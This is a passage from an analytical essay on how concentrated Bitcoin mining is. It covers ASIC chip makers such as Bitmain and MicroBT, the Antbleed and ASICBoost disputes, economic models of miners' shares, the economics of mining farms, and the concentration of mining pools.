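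The result is a monopoly in chips but not in mining. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, once the machines have been sold, miners compete as in an earlier model by Dimitri, who found that Bitcoin's rules prevent a mining monopoly. In the example, A's margin depends on its cost advantage over B. If B cut its cost to $520, A could charge only $519. A would still have the whole market but would make $19 a machine instead of $99.

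This result depends heavily on several assumptions. A must be able to make as many machines as miners want, and deliver them as soon as B can. The machines must be equally reliable, and buyers must not mind depending on one supplier. A must also keep its cost advantage from one generation to the next. If A's foundry will make only 60% of the machines that miners want, the other buyers have to go to B, and both companies can charge more than $600.

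Foundries do limit production in this way. Capponi and colleagues mention a period when Bitmain doubled its prices and sold machines months before it could ship them. Such shortages leave room for a second maker, even one with higher costs. The market shares in 2019 look like those expected when production is limited, while the 2024 shares are closer to the single-producer result.

Capponi and colleagues build a different model, in which separate companies make the machines and each miner can get only a limited amount of cheap electricity. A miner with inefficient machines gains more from an upgrade than one with efficient ones. Better hardware can therefore help smaller miners catch up, even if they all buy it from one company. This only works if small miners can get the new machines on similar terms, which they rarely could in 2013.

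They also took it as fact that manufacturers did little mining. Canaan and Ebang, two smaller makers, had a policy against it at the time. This is no longer true of the whole industry. Wu Blockchain's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a Chinese digest of mining news, reports that in June 2026 Canaan mined 64 bitcoins and Bitdeer mined 990, with 73 EH/s of its own hash rate.

### New makers and slower progress

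MicroBT is the clearest evidence that another company could take a large market share from Bitmain. Its founder, Yang Zuoxing, had led chip design at Bitmain and was responsible for the S7 and S9. He left in 2016 after a dispute with Zhan over shares in the company, according to Cryptonary's *Cryptocurrency mining manufacturers heating up* (2019). Bitmain sued him for infringing its intellectual property but later dropped the case. Few other potential entrants had designed the leading product, so MicroBT's success does not show that entry was easy.

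Bitmain narrowly regained its technical lead in 2020 with the Antminer S19 Pro, which used about 30 J/TH, compared with 31 for MicroBT's best machine and 42 for Canaan's. By then Bitmain's founders had fallen out, and Wu had removed Zhan from the company. Zhan later returned, and Wu left in 2021 and took over Bitdeer. Bitdeer at first rented space to other miners and now designs its own chips.

Intel entered the market in April 2022 with a mining chip called Blockscale, which it rated at a competitive efficiency of up to 26 J/TH. Several large miners were customers. The price of bitcoin fell by more than half in 2022, and in April 2023 Intel announced that it would stop selling the chip, saying it was giving priority to its manufacturing business. Intel had far more money and design experience than Bitmain, but it also had larger businesses to protect, and it left the market after one generation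 of chips.

TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* argues that slower progress in chipmaking has opened the market to new firms since 2022. It names Bitdeer, Auradine (backed by the American miner MARA) and Block (a payments company that sells mining hardware under the name Proto).

Progress in energy efficiency has slowed. Energy per hash fell about 55-fold between Canaan's first Avalon of 2013, which Fidelity rates at 6,000 J/TH, and the S9 of December 2015. It fell by another factor of nearly four by the time of the S19 Pro in 2020. The most efficient machine on sale in early 2025, at 12 J/TH, was only two and a half times as efficient as the S19 Pro. When a machine stays competitive for several years, a newcomer that arrives six months late loses a much smaller share of its potential sales.

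Slower progress also makes it easier to match the leader. ASIC makers have used much the same basic design since 2014, and most of the gains have come from better foundry processes, which rivals can buy too. By December 2024, MicroBT had a 15.5 J/TH machine comparable to Bitmain's S21 Pro, according to TheEnergyMag's *$30bn Opportunity for Bitcoin ASIC Makers*.

Yet Bitmain's share was about 80% long after the slowdown began. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, all makers outside the top three together accounted for only 0.9% of the hash rate. The survey counts machines already in use, so a successful new maker would take several years to show up in it. Cambridge also reports that progress picked up again from 2023. Still, comparable efficiency has not been enough to win comparable sales, which fits the view that foundry capacity and dependable delivery matter more.

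To get around the shortage of capacity, Bitdeer designed its SEALMINER A4 for a process a couple of generations behind TSMC's newest, where there is less competition. The chip reuses electric charge several times instead of discharging it after each operation. Bitdeer expected the machine to use 5 J/TH, less than half as much as the best machine of early 2025. If designs like this work at scale, access to the newest process will be less of an advantage.

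Falling margins are another sign of competition. The fall took years, although the headline of Wu Blockchain's July 2026 digest describes a plunge in machine makers' profits. Yang said that peak gross margins in the industry fell from 80–90% in 2017 to 20–30% in 2025. His 2017 figure looks high, since Bitmain's overall gross margin was 57% that year, but a fall from 57% would still be large.

This roughly matches the single-producer example, in which the leader keeps most of the sales but can't charge as much for each machine once the second-best maker catches up. Weak demand is an equally plausible cause. By the summer of 2026 the price of bitcoin had fallen 46% in a year, mining difficulty was 19.9% below its peak, and many mining companies were putting their money into AI data centres. We can't tell from margins alone which cause matters more.

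### What a dominant supplier can do

In April 2017 an anonymous website revealed a flaw in the software on Bitmain's machines, which it called Antbleed. Every one to eleven minutes, an affected machine sent its serial number and network addresses to a server that Bitmain controlled. If the server returned "false", the machine stopped mining. The software did not verify the server's identity, so an outsider who intercepted the connection could also switch machines off. The website estimated that the flaw might affect up to 70% of the world's mining equipment.

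Bitmain replied that it had intended the feature to let owners shut down machines that were stolen or that a hosting company refused to return. It said that it had never finished the feature and had no malicious purpose, and it released software with the feature removed. No one showed that Bitmain had used the feature to stop a customer's machine. But Bitmain had shipped the code for about nine months, and customers who had not studied the software did not know about it.

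Miners can now reduce this risk by replacing a machine's firmware, the software that controls it. Among the 31 firms that answered Cambridge Judge Business School's question about firmware, the manufacturer's own firmware controlled only 44.4% of the hash rate. A product called Vnish controlled 26.4%, and software that miners had written themselves controlled 17.6%. Control over firmware is much less concentrated than chip design, but new firmware can't remove a flaw built into the chip.

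A second dispute that month concerned ASICBoost, a method of saving work when hashing. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte pieces, so an 80-byte block header takes two. A miner using ASICBoost finds several first pieces that fit the same second piece. The chip can then do some of the calculations for the second piece once and reuse the results, which saves roughly 20% of the work.

A miner can create the different first pieces openly, by changing a version number in the header, or covertly, by rearranging the payments in the block, which is hard to detect. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, reported finding circuits for ASICBoost in a mining chip he had examined, but did not name the manufacturer. He also pointed out that SegWit, a proposed upgrade to Bitcoin, would obstruct the covert method, which gave anyone using that method a reason to oppose the upgrade.

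Many people took this as an accusation against Bitmain, which had been reluctant to support SegWit. Bitmain confirmed that its chips could use ASICBoost but said it had tried the method only on a test network. It denied that ASICBoost was why it had resisted the upgrade. SegWit took effect in August 2017, and in October 2018 Bitmain released firmware that let S9 owners use the open form of ASICBoost.

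The dispute over ASICBoost showed that a chip designer could sell machines without telling buyers about a feature that would save them a large part of their electricity bill, though it never established that Bitmain had secretly used ASICBoost. If a miner spends half of its income on electricity, cutting that bill by 20% raises what is left by a fifth. A designer that also mines could keep such a saving for itself.

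Bitmain also mined for itself, but mining became a smaller part of its business. According to BitMEX Research, Bitmain's own mining brought in 18.4% of its revenue in 2016 and 3.3% in early 2018. Mining revenue grew by 250% in 2017, but its share fell because machine sales grew much faster. Bitmain's mining pools gave it more influence over the blockchain than its own machines did. The pools directed just over 40% of Bitcoin's hash rate in early 2018, according to Fortune.

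### Sophgo and official action

Zhan also co-founded Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. US export rules had prevented TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC found that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo and stopped supplying the company.

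Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, but in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell companies on the list products covered by US export controls. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips of the matching design. TSMC could cut off Sophgo within weeks, but only after someone had found one of the chips in the finished product. By then, most of the chips had probably reached Huawei.

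Bitmain is a separate company from Sophgo, and the action against Sophgo was not a finding against it. In late 2024 and early 2025, US customs officers held shipments of Bitmain's machines at several ports, then began releasing them in March 2025. Bitmain had meanwhile set up production lines in the United States, amid fears of higher tariffs. It still depended on foreign foundries for its chips, so this changed where it assembled machines more than who controlled the supply of chips.

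In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had been investigating whether Bitmain's machines could be used to spy or to disrupt the power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control machines remotely from China and said it knew of no such investigation. The national-security paper on Chinese dominance similarly argues that switching many machines on or off together could destabilise the grid, because large farms use so much electricity. Antbleed, a feature in Bitmain's 2017 firmware, shows that a remote switch is technically feasible, but it is not evidence that current machines have one.

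## Industrial mining farms

Most of the hash rate ended up in mining farms, which run thousands of machines at one site, usually where electricity is cheap. Bitmain's lead in chips did not by itself determine who would mine, because the company sold machines to miners of every size and its customers could have been mostly households.

### Why mining left the home

Every miner sells the same product at the same market price, so miners compete almost entirely on cost. Among the firms that Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed in 2024, electricity made up 81% of cash running costs, which exclude the price of the machines. The firms paid between $20 and $65 per megawatt-hour, with a median of $45 (4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour).

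One petahash per second (PH/s) is 1,000 TH/s. The electricity to run that much hash rate for a day costs

*0.024 × energy per hash in J/TH × electricity price in $/MWh*

At the end of 2024, one PH/s earned about $54.30 a day. Dividing that figure by 0.024 and by the electricity price gives the least efficient machine that could still pay for its own power:

| Electricity price per MWh | Who pays it | Least efficient machine that breaks even |
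|---|---|---|
| $20 | cheapest firm in the survey | 113 J/TH |
| $45 | median firm | 50 J/TH |
| $65 | most expensive firm | 35 J/TH |
| $200 | a household paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | 11 J/TH |

The most efficient machine on sale at the time used 12 J/TH. A household paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity would therefore have lost money running one, even if the machine had been free.

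Cheap power also keeps old machines in use for longer. Between January 2020 and December 2024, the price of bitcoin rose about 13-fold, but difficulty rose more than eightfold and two halvings cut the new coins per block by three-quarters, so income per PH/s fell by 60%. At the end of this period, an Antminer S9, which uses about 100 J/TH, earned more than its electricity cost only for owners who paid less than $23 per MWh.

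Prices also swing widely as they fall. Cambridge calculated that a 30 J/TH machine using power at $50/MWh would have kept 91% of its income after electricity at the best moment in those five years, and less than 10% at the worst. At $200/MWh, the same machine would have kept 64% at the best moment, but at the worst its electricity would have cost more than three and a half times what it earned.

To see what this means for a whole site, suppose a farm has 100 megawatts (MW) of power at the median price of $45. It buys recent machines that make 230 TH/s each at 15 J/TH. Each machine draws about 3.45 kilowatts, so the farm can run about 29,000 of them if we ignore the power for cooling. At end-of-2024 rates, the daily accounts look like this:

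- The machines earn about $362,000.
- Electricity costs $108,000.
- Other running costs, at the survey's median of $10.50 per MWh, come to $25,000.
- That leaves about $229,000 to pay for the machines.

At roughly $6,300 each, the machines cost about $183 million, which the farm would earn back in a little over two years if income stays the same. In the household with 20-cent power, one of these machines would earn $12.50 a day and use $16.60 of electricity. The farm would have had about 0.8% of the network's hash rate. This was not unusual, as the 49 firms in the survey averaged about 150 MW each, for a total of 7.3 GW.

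Large sites have other advantages besides a lower price per kilowatt-hour. Capponi and colleagues note that mining firms sign wholesale agreements with power companies, which a household can't do. Large buyers also negotiate machine prices privately. In earlier Cambridge surveys, small miners said they struggled to get new machines on time and to raise the money for them. Large miners worried much less about these problems. In the 2024 survey, 60% of firms named hedging power prices as a key way to manage risk. A large site can also spread the cost of transformers, cooling and technicians over thousands of machines.

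These factors explain why farms replaced home mining, but not how many farms there should be or how many companies should own them.

### Small cost gaps and large shares

In *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018), Arnosti and Weinberg argue that the number should be small. In their basic model, miners share a fixed prize in proportion to their hash rate. Miner *i* pays a cost cᵢ for each unit of hash rate and can buy any number of units at that cost. Each miner chooses the amount that gives it the highest profit, given what the others choose. There is exactly one outcome in which nobody wants to change their choice:

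*share of miner i = max(1 − cᵢ ÷ c\*, 0)*

Here c\* is the number that makes the shares add up to 100%. It is also what each unit of hash rate earns, so a miner with a higher cost stays out because it would lose money.

Suppose three miners have costs of $4, $5 and $6 a day per unit. Their shares must satisfy

*(1 − 4 ÷ c\*) + (1 − 5 ÷ c\*) + (1 − 6 ÷ c\*) = 1*

which gives c\* = 15 ÷ 2 = $7.50. The shares are 46.7%, 33.3% and 20%. If the total prize is $750 a day, the three miners run 100 units between them. A fourth miner with a cost of $8 would lose 50 cents a day on its first unit, so it doesn't mine.

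The $4 miner stops at a 46.7% share because each unit it adds lowers the income from the units it already has. At that share, an extra unit raises its total income by only 53.3% of $7.50, or $4, which is exactly what the unit costs. The $6 miner owns fewer units, so it loses less of its existing income when it adds another.

If all miners had the same costs, they would have equal shares, but modest cost gaps are enough to make the shares very unequal. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that if one miner's costs are 20% below those of another active miner, the cheaper one must have at least 20% of the entire network. They also show that a miner takes part only if the percentages by which each cheaper rival's costs are below its own add up to less than 100. For the $8 miner, the gaps are 50%, 37.5% and 25%, which add up to 112.5, so it does not take part.

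In another of the paper's examples, every miner's cost is less than twice that of the lowest-cost miner. Only seven miners take part, and the two with the lowest costs hold more than two-thirds of the hash rate.

Economies of scale make the result more extreme. Arnosti and Weinberg model them by making a miner's reward proportional to its spending raised to a power α slightly above 1. This covers anything that gives a large miner more reward per dollar, such as cheaper cooling per machine or a strategy of withholding blocks. If α is 1.05, a miner who spends twice as much gets about 2.07 times the effective hash rate.

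A miner's best choice then satisfies

*spending = α × share × (1 − share)*

with spending measured as a fraction of the prize. Nobody mines at a loss, so spending can't exceed the miner's share of the prize. That requires α × (1 − share) to be at most 1, and so every active miner must have a share of at least 1 − 1 ÷ α. Since the shares add up to 100%, there can be at most α ÷ (α − 1) miners. With α = 1.05 the limit is 21, and with α = 1.1 it is 11, even if all miners have identical costs.

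Scale can also protect early miners. With α = 1.05, in one possible outcome, 21 equal miners keep out a newcomer whose costs are 4.5% lower than theirs. The newcomer would have to start large to benefit from scale, but that would reduce what everyone earns, including itself.

How much of this applies to real farms depends on how far the benefits of scale extend. A 100 MW site probably has much lower overheads per machine than a 1 MW site. A company with ten such sites may not gain much over a company with one, apart from better terms on machines. Capponi and colleagues think the gains from opening further sites are limited, because doubling the hash rate only doubles the expected reward. If so, economies of scale explain the large size of farms much better than they explain why there should be only about 20 owners.

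### When the cheap power runs out

The basic model also assumes that the lowest-cost miner can keep growing without its unit costs rising, an assumption Capponi and colleagues reject. A miner's contract with a power company usually covers a fixed amount of electricity, and a miner with very cheap power from one dam or gas field can't get ten times as much at the same price.

They therefore add a cost that rises with size. A miner with hash rate *h* pays *ch* as before, plus *(γ ÷ 2) × h²*, where γ (gamma) measures how tight the limit on capacity is. Each additional unit of hash rate now costs *c + γh*, so the cost of adding a unit rises as the miner grows. If γ is zero, the result is the same as in Arnosti and Weinberg's basic model.

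A fixed cap shows the effect more simply. Take the same four miners and the same prize of $750, but let the $4 miner have enough power for only 20 units:

| Cost per unit | Share with no caps | $4 miner limited to 20 units | Every miner limited to 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 46.7% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| $5 | 33.3% | 41.4% | 26.7% |
| $6 | 20.0% | 29.7% | 26.7% |
| $8 | 0% | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| Income per unit | $7.50 | $8.53 | $10.00 |
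| HHI | 3,690 | 3,150 | 2,530 |

When the $4 miner stops growing, total hash rate is lower, so each unit earns more and the $8 miner can enter the market. But much of the share the $4 miner loses goes to the $5 miner, which becomes the largest. Concentration falls a long way only when all the low-cost miners have used all the power available to them, as in the last column, where the HHI is close to 2,500, the lowest possible with four miners.

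Caps also make the miners' shares depend on the size of the prize. Without caps, doubling the prize would make the first three miners double their hash rate, and the shares would stay the same. With a cap on every miner, the first three couldn't grow. The $8 miner would expand to its own cap, and each of the four would have 25%. In this kind of model, a higher bitcoin price makes mining less concentrated.

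In Capponi and colleagues' model, better hardware helps smaller miners catch up because every active miner replaces the same fraction of its old machines, which closes part of the gap between its cost and the cost of the newest hardware. If an upgrade closed half of each miner's gap to the $4 miner, costs of $4, $5, $6 and $8 would become $4, $4.50, $5 and $6. Even without caps, the largest share would then fall from 46.7% to 38.5%, and the fourth miner could take part, with a share of 7.7%.

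This depends on why the smaller miners have high costs. If they have old machines, new ones will help them catch up. If they have expensive electricity, a new machine that halves energy use will halve everyone's power bill and leave the percentage gaps unchanged. Costs of $4, $5 and $6 become $2, $2.50 and $3, and the shares are again 46.7%, 33.3% and 20%. A power limit doesn't change this, since the capped miner can also run twice as much hash rate on the same connection. Capponi and colleagues treat the newest machines as equally cheap to run for everyone, which leaves out lasting differences in power prices, but they expect cheap electricity to matter more as progress in hardware slows.

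They also assume that upgrading is harder for smaller miners, but that miners of every size still replace the same fraction of their machines. If a small miner had to wait six months longer for delivery, it would catch up more slowly, or not at all.

What mainly separates the two models, then, is whether a low-cost miner can expand indefinitely at the same cost per unit.

### What the evidence says about power limits

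Capponi and colleagues calibrated their model to Bitcoin between January 2020 and April 2021, using the average daily reward of $20 million and the average hash rate of 120 EH/s. They assumed there were 20 miners. The miner with the lowest costs had the newest Bitmain machine and paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The other miners' costs were spread evenly up to the level at which mining becomes unprofitable.

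With these numbers, their formula gives the largest miner 10% of the hash rate, and the six largest together a little over half. If we set γ to zero and keep the same 20 costs, only four miners remain, and the two with the lowest costs have 73% of the hash rate. If we restore the power limit and let every miner close half the gap to the newest machine, the largest share falls to about 7%, and it takes eight miners to reach half.

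In the calibrated model, better hardware barely changed the estimated cost of attacking the network, because an attacker had to match a higher hash rate but paid less for each hash. A higher mining reward raised the cost substantially.

The calibration illustrates how much power limits could matter, but it can't show that they do. Capponi and colleagues chose the value of γ that made the model reproduce the actual hash rate, rather than measuring γ directly. They also made rough assumptions about the number of miners and the spread of their costs, though they report that using 10 or 50 miners instead of 20 made little difference to their conclusions.

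Their statistical test compares three-month changes in the hash rate from 2017 to 2021 with changes in the reward one quarter earlier. If miners could expand freely, doubling the reward should double the hash rate. With the paper's version of the power limit, it should raise the hash rate by only about 41%, a factor of the square root of two. On average, the hash rate responded like the reward raised to the power 0.29, which means a doubling of the reward went with about 22% more hash rate, on top of the general upward trend.

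That is well short of a doubling, as they expected, but a shortage of machines would produce the same pattern. Makers needed months to fill orders, so it is hard to distinguish miners who had no more power from those waiting for deliveries with a test that looks one quarter ahead. The 102 observations also overlap, since each covers three months and a new one starts every two weeks, so they provide less information than 102 independent ones would.

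In Cambridge's 2024 survey, 47% of mining firms named a lack of places to deploy machines as a high or very high constraint on their growth. 45% said the same of logistics, such as machine shortages and late deliveries.

The survey's cost figures also allow a rough test of the model without limits. A quarter of the firms had running costs of $50.80 per MWh or less, and another quarter had running costs of $65 or more. Machines would add about $50 per MWh for the 100 MW farm if they lasted four years. If they added $50 to every firm's costs, a firm at $100.80 would have costs 12% below those of a firm at $115. By Arnosti and Weinberg's rule, every firm in the cheapest quarter should then have at least 12% of the network. There were at least eight such firms, so together they should have had nearly all of it.

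In fact, all 49 respondents together had 48%, or about 1% each on average. Differences in the age of their machines could narrow some of the cost gaps, but hardly enough to explain such a large error in the prediction. The miners with the lowest costs evidently could not expand as much as the model without limits predicts.

### How many owners hold half

Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, measured ownership by tracing the payments that mining pools make to their members on the public blockchain after finding a block. Each pool pays differently, often through several layers of addresses, so Makarov and Schoar wrote a separate tracing program for each of the large pools they followed. By the end of 2020, those pools collected close to 90% of all mining rewards, and the programs could trace about 90% of the pools' payments to individual miners.

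"Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market" found that the top 10% of miners had 90% of the mining capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, had close to half. After allowing for the pools it could not trace, the paper estimates that the largest 55 to 60 miners held at least half of all hash rate at the end of 2020.

The true number of owners was probably lower. About half of the traced capacity belonged to miners whose rewards went straight to an account at an exchange. Makarov and Schoar could not tell which of these accounts had the same owner, so they counted each address as a separate miner, and a company with ten addresses would appear as ten small miners.

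A 2017 Cambridge study estimated that eleven large organisations had more than half of the professional mining sector. Makarov and Schoar found that fewer than 50 miners typically controlled half of mining capacity between 2015 and 2017. The Cambridge figure left out amateurs and relied on what companies reported, so the two estimates may be closer than they look. Between a dozen and 60 owners seems a fair range for the period.

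The number of miners that made up half of mining capacity also changed with the market. It was as high as 250 at the start of 2018, just after the price of bitcoin rose steeply. Makarov and Schoar conclude that large miners mostly keep operating while small ones enter and leave. This fits a setting where power is limited and a larger reward draws in higher-cost miners. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, by contrast, the reward has no effect on any miner's share.

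The fit is imperfect, since the number was back below 50 at the end of 2020 even though the price had been rising for months. The halving of May 2020 had pushed out some small miners, and newcomers could not respond quickly because machines were scarce by then.

The companies themselves report more recent figures. Bitdeer reported 71 EH/s for December 2025, about 6% of the network. By June 2026 its hash rate had barely grown, but it mined 990 bitcoins that month, a little over 7% of the roughly 13,500 new coins. Its share rose mainly because other miners had switched machines off as the price fell. Canaan mined 64 bitcoins in the same month, about 0.5% of the total. MARA's pool directed 4.6% of the hash rate in the second half of 2024, which roughly indicates the company's own share if it owned most of the machines in the pool.

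### Owned, hosted and rented machines

Many farms host machines owned by customers, who pay for space, power and maintenance and keep the coins. The customer decides which pool to join and when to sell the machine, and the host controls the electricity.

Suppose a company's sites hold 10% of the network's computing power. The company owns machines with 4%, and thirty customers own the other 6%. If the company goes bankrupt or a government orders it to shut down, the customers' machines stop too, and the network loses the full 10%. The customers can move their machines, but they first have to find another site with spare power, then ship and install everything, which takes far longer than changing pools.

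Makarov and Schoar's method identifies who received the coins but not where the machines stood. Bitdeer's reported figure likewise covers its own hash rate and excludes any machines it hosts for others. Measures of ownership can therefore understate how much hash rate depends on a single operator.

Separate owners can also depend on the same power supply. In April 2021, after an accident at a coal mine, the authorities cut off electricity in Xinjiang, China, for a weekend, and the world's hash rate fell by more than 35%. Makarov and Schoar found that of 5,012 miners who had been receiving payments every day, 1,158 lost at least a fifth of their capacity, including 460 who lost all of it. The others affected presumably had machines in more than one place.

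Some companies rent out hash rate, so a customer can decide for a while what a machine works on without owning it. Capponi and colleagues point out that for many small coins, the hash rate available to rent is far greater than that of the coin's whole network. A project at the MIT Media Lab detected more than 40 successful attacks on proof-of-work coins in the two years from June 2019, and found signs that some of the attackers had used rented machines. Attackers who rented would have had no investment in mining hardware to lose if the coin collapsed.

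Even with these complications, ownership is far less concentrated than chip supply. One designer made most of the machines in use in 2024, whereas it took dozens of owners to reach half of the hash rate at the end of 2020. The HHI cannot exceed 100 times the largest percentage share, so if the largest owner had 15%, twice Bitdeer's share in June 2026, the HHI for ownership would be at most 1,500. The HHI for chips in the Cambridge survey was about 6,950. Hosting could make control of mining sites more concentrated than ownership, but a single host would need more than 80% of the network to match the chip market's HHI.

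Mining is physically harder to expand than chip design. Once a company has a working chip design, it can sell chips to any number of sites, limited mainly by foundry capacity. A miner that wants to double a 100 MW farm has to find another 100 MW of cheap electricity, and the cheapest places may already be taken.

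## Mining pools

Mining pools make control over what goes into blocks far more concentrated than ownership of the machines. In early October 2026, three pools directed more than half of Bitcoin's hash rate, even though their members owned most of the machines and could point them elsewhere.

### Why miners share their luck

Suppose a miner has one modern machine that makes 200 TH/s, on a network of 932 EH/s, close to Bitcoin's size in 2026. The machine makes one guess in every 4.66 million. At 144 blocks a day, the average wait for a block is

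*4,660,000 ÷ 144 ≈ 32,400 days*

or about 89 years. Over a five-year working life, the machine has a 5.5% chance of finding even one. At $85,930 per bitcoin, the price that Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave in early October 2026, its average income would be about $3,000 a year. In practice almost every owner would get nothing, and a lucky few would get about $270,000 at once.

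Blocks arrive at random, so a miner who expects *N* blocks will typically get about √*N* more or fewer. As a fraction of expected income, the swing is 1 ÷ √*N*:

| Miner | Expected blocks in 30 days | Typical swing in income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 0.0009 | 3,300% |
| 1,000 machines | 0.93 | 104% |
| 30,000 machines | 28 | 19% |
| Pool with 5% of the network | 216 | 7% |
| Pool with 30% of the network | 1,296 | 3% |

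Even an owner of 1,000 machines who mines alone has a 40% chance of earning nothing in a given month, and must still pay for electricity. An owner of 30,000 machines could manage without a pool but would earn less in some months.

None of this depends on the type of chip. If 4.66 million equal graphics cards ran the whole network, each would also take an average of 89 years to find a block. Pools began in late 2010, when people mined on CPUs and graphics cards, more than two years before the first ASIC machine reached a customer.

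Faster chips changed how pools communicate with machines. The nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values. An AMD 7970 GPU took six seconds to try them all, and a 200 TH/s machine takes about 21 millionths of a second. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, early pools used a method called getwork, in which machines kept returning to the server for new work. Stratum V1 replaced it in late 2012 and let each machine generate new work for itself.

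### Shares and block templates

A pool works like this:

1. The operator chooses payments and arranges them in a block template. The template includes a transaction that sends the reward to the pool.
2. The pool's server sends each machine a job based on the template.
3. The machine guesses as usual, but reports any hash below a much easier target than the network's. Each such result is called a share.
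4. The pool pays members according to the shares they submit.
5. Occasionally a share also meets the network's target, and the pool publishes the block.

If the pool sets the target so that a 200 TH/s machine finds a share every ten seconds, a share takes about 2 × 10^15 guesses. A block takes about 5.6 × 10^23, so roughly one share in 280 million is also a block. The machine submits about 8,640 shares a day, enough for the pool to estimate its hash rate to within about 1%. A member who finds a block can't redirect the reward, because changing the payment address would change the hash.

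Under Stratum V1, a pool member works on a block without seeing most of its contents, because the mining machine doesn't need the list of payments. Software hashes the payments together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains for the block header. To recalculate that hash after changing the reward transaction, the machine needs only one hash from each level, so twelve hashes are enough for about 4,000 payments.

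The pool operator chooses which payments to include in a block and which earlier block to extend. It usually receives the reward and then pays the members. Each machine's owner still controls it, so Ovezik and colleagues distinguish the mining power a party owns from the power others have delegated to it.

### Payout schemes and the reserves they need

Pools differ in who bears the risk of bad luck. Under pay-per-last-N-shares (PPLNS), members split the rewards of the blocks the pool finds, so they earn less in an unlucky week. Under pay-per-share (PPS), the pool pays a fixed sum for every share, whether or not it finds blocks. Full pay-per-share (FPPS) adds an average amount for transaction fees. PPS+ pays a fixed sum per share for new coins and passes on transaction fees as the pool earns them.

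In the example above, a share is worth 3.125 bitcoins divided by 280 million, or about a tenth of a cent. An FPPS pool would pay the machine around $8 a day, minus its fee. For a miner with a monthly power bill, daily income is much more useful than an 89-year wait for a block.

The operator needs savings to make such a promise. Suppose it charges 2% and we ignore its running costs. It makes a small average profit, but its income rises and falls with luck while its payments to members don't. A standard approximation for random walks gives

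*chance of ever running out of money ≈ e^(−2 × charge × reserve)*

where the reserve is a number of block rewards. To keep the chance at one in a thousand, the operator needs about 173 block rewards, which is 540 bitcoins or $46 million at the October 2026 price.

The formula does not include the pool's size. A pool with 30% of the network earns 173 block rewards in four days, but a pool with 1% takes four months to earn as many. Fixed payments therefore favour large pools, or pools with rich owners, whatever chips their members use. A small operator can charge higher fees, move some of the risk to its members, or pass their work to a larger pool that pays per share.

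By October 2026, pools with at least 49% of the hash rate offered FPPS or PPS+, according to Hashrate Index. It listed no payout method for Foundry, the largest pool, that month, but had listed it as FPPS in May. Including Foundry brings the total to about 76%.

### GHash.io reaches half

In January 2014 GHash.io, a pool linked to the exchange CEX.IO, reached more than 42% of the network's mining power. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack* (2014) reported that miners were leaving and that the pool's share had dropped to 38% within a day.

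Luck could explain a drop of that size. If the figures counted one day's blocks, about 144, the measured share of a pool with a steady 40% would typically be about four percentage points too high or too low. CoinDesk (2014) later reported that GHash.io had also temporarily stopped accepting new independent mining facilities and planned to let CEX.IO's users mine through other pools.

These measures did not last or were not enough. GHash.io passed half of the hash rate in mid-June 2014. Pick (2014), in *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*, reported that the price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours before recovering, and that nobody saw suspicious activity on the network. CoinDesk's *Ghash.io* reported that BitFury, the chip maker and miner, had announced on 13 June that it would withdraw more than 1 PH/s. That was only about 1% of the network at the time.

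GHash.io said it would never attack Bitcoin. At a July meeting meant for the leading pools, it pledged to ask miners to leave if its share of mining power approached 39.99%. SiliconANGLE (2014) reported only five participants, including two makers of mining machines and the Bitcoin Foundation, and doubted that GHash.io would keep its word. GHash.io's share did fall afterwards, and the pool closed in 2016.

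Members could leave GHash.io, and some did, but the pool gained more hash rate than it lost in the five months between the first alarm and its reaching a majority of the network's hash rate. Miners were reacting to the pool's share, which anyone could look up, but a pool can also misuse its position in less visible ways.

### Who directs the hash rate now

b10c (2025), in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, traced pool shares through the labels that pools leave in their blocks. b10c is a pseudonymous developer who monitors mining pools. Foundry, an American pool, mined its first blocks at the end of 2020. A year later it was the largest pool, with about 17% of the hash rate, and by January 2023 it had 30%.

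| Pool | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 35.8% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 19.5% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 9.4% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 13.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 2.8% | 10.7% | 7.0% |

The 2024 figures come from Cambridge and the others from Hashrate Index. The October column covers 1,008 blocks, about a week, so luck could move the larger shares by one or two points, but Foundry's decline since 2024 is too large to be luck. Between the second half of 2024 and October 2026, the HHI for pools fell from about 1,990 to 1,620, and the number of pools needed for a majority rose from two to three.

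Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* credits Foundry's growth to its close relationships with North American miners and hosting companies. Foundry's backer is Digital Currency Group, an investment company, so the growth is hard to attribute to chip design. Bitmain's dominance in mining machines probably helps AntPool, which it owns, because AntPool is the default choice for many of Bitmain's business partners.

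However, concentration in chips and in pools has not risen and fallen together. b10c found that pools were least concentrated in May 2017, when the two largest had less than 30% between them, even though Bitmain sold about three-quarters of mining hardware that year. The 2017 figure makes pools look more independent than they were, because it counts each pool separately and Bitmain owned more than one.

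### Different names, the same block

Some smaller pools appear to use block templates from a larger one. They add their own name and payment address but leave the rest of the block unchanged, a practice called proxy pooling.

For *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), b10c recorded 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024. Every five minutes, b10c compared the pools' latest jobs using the list of hashes in each job. Later hashes cover many more payments, so b10c gave each hash twice the weight of the one before. If the first seven of ten hashes match, a simple count gives 70% similarity, but the weighted score is about 12%.

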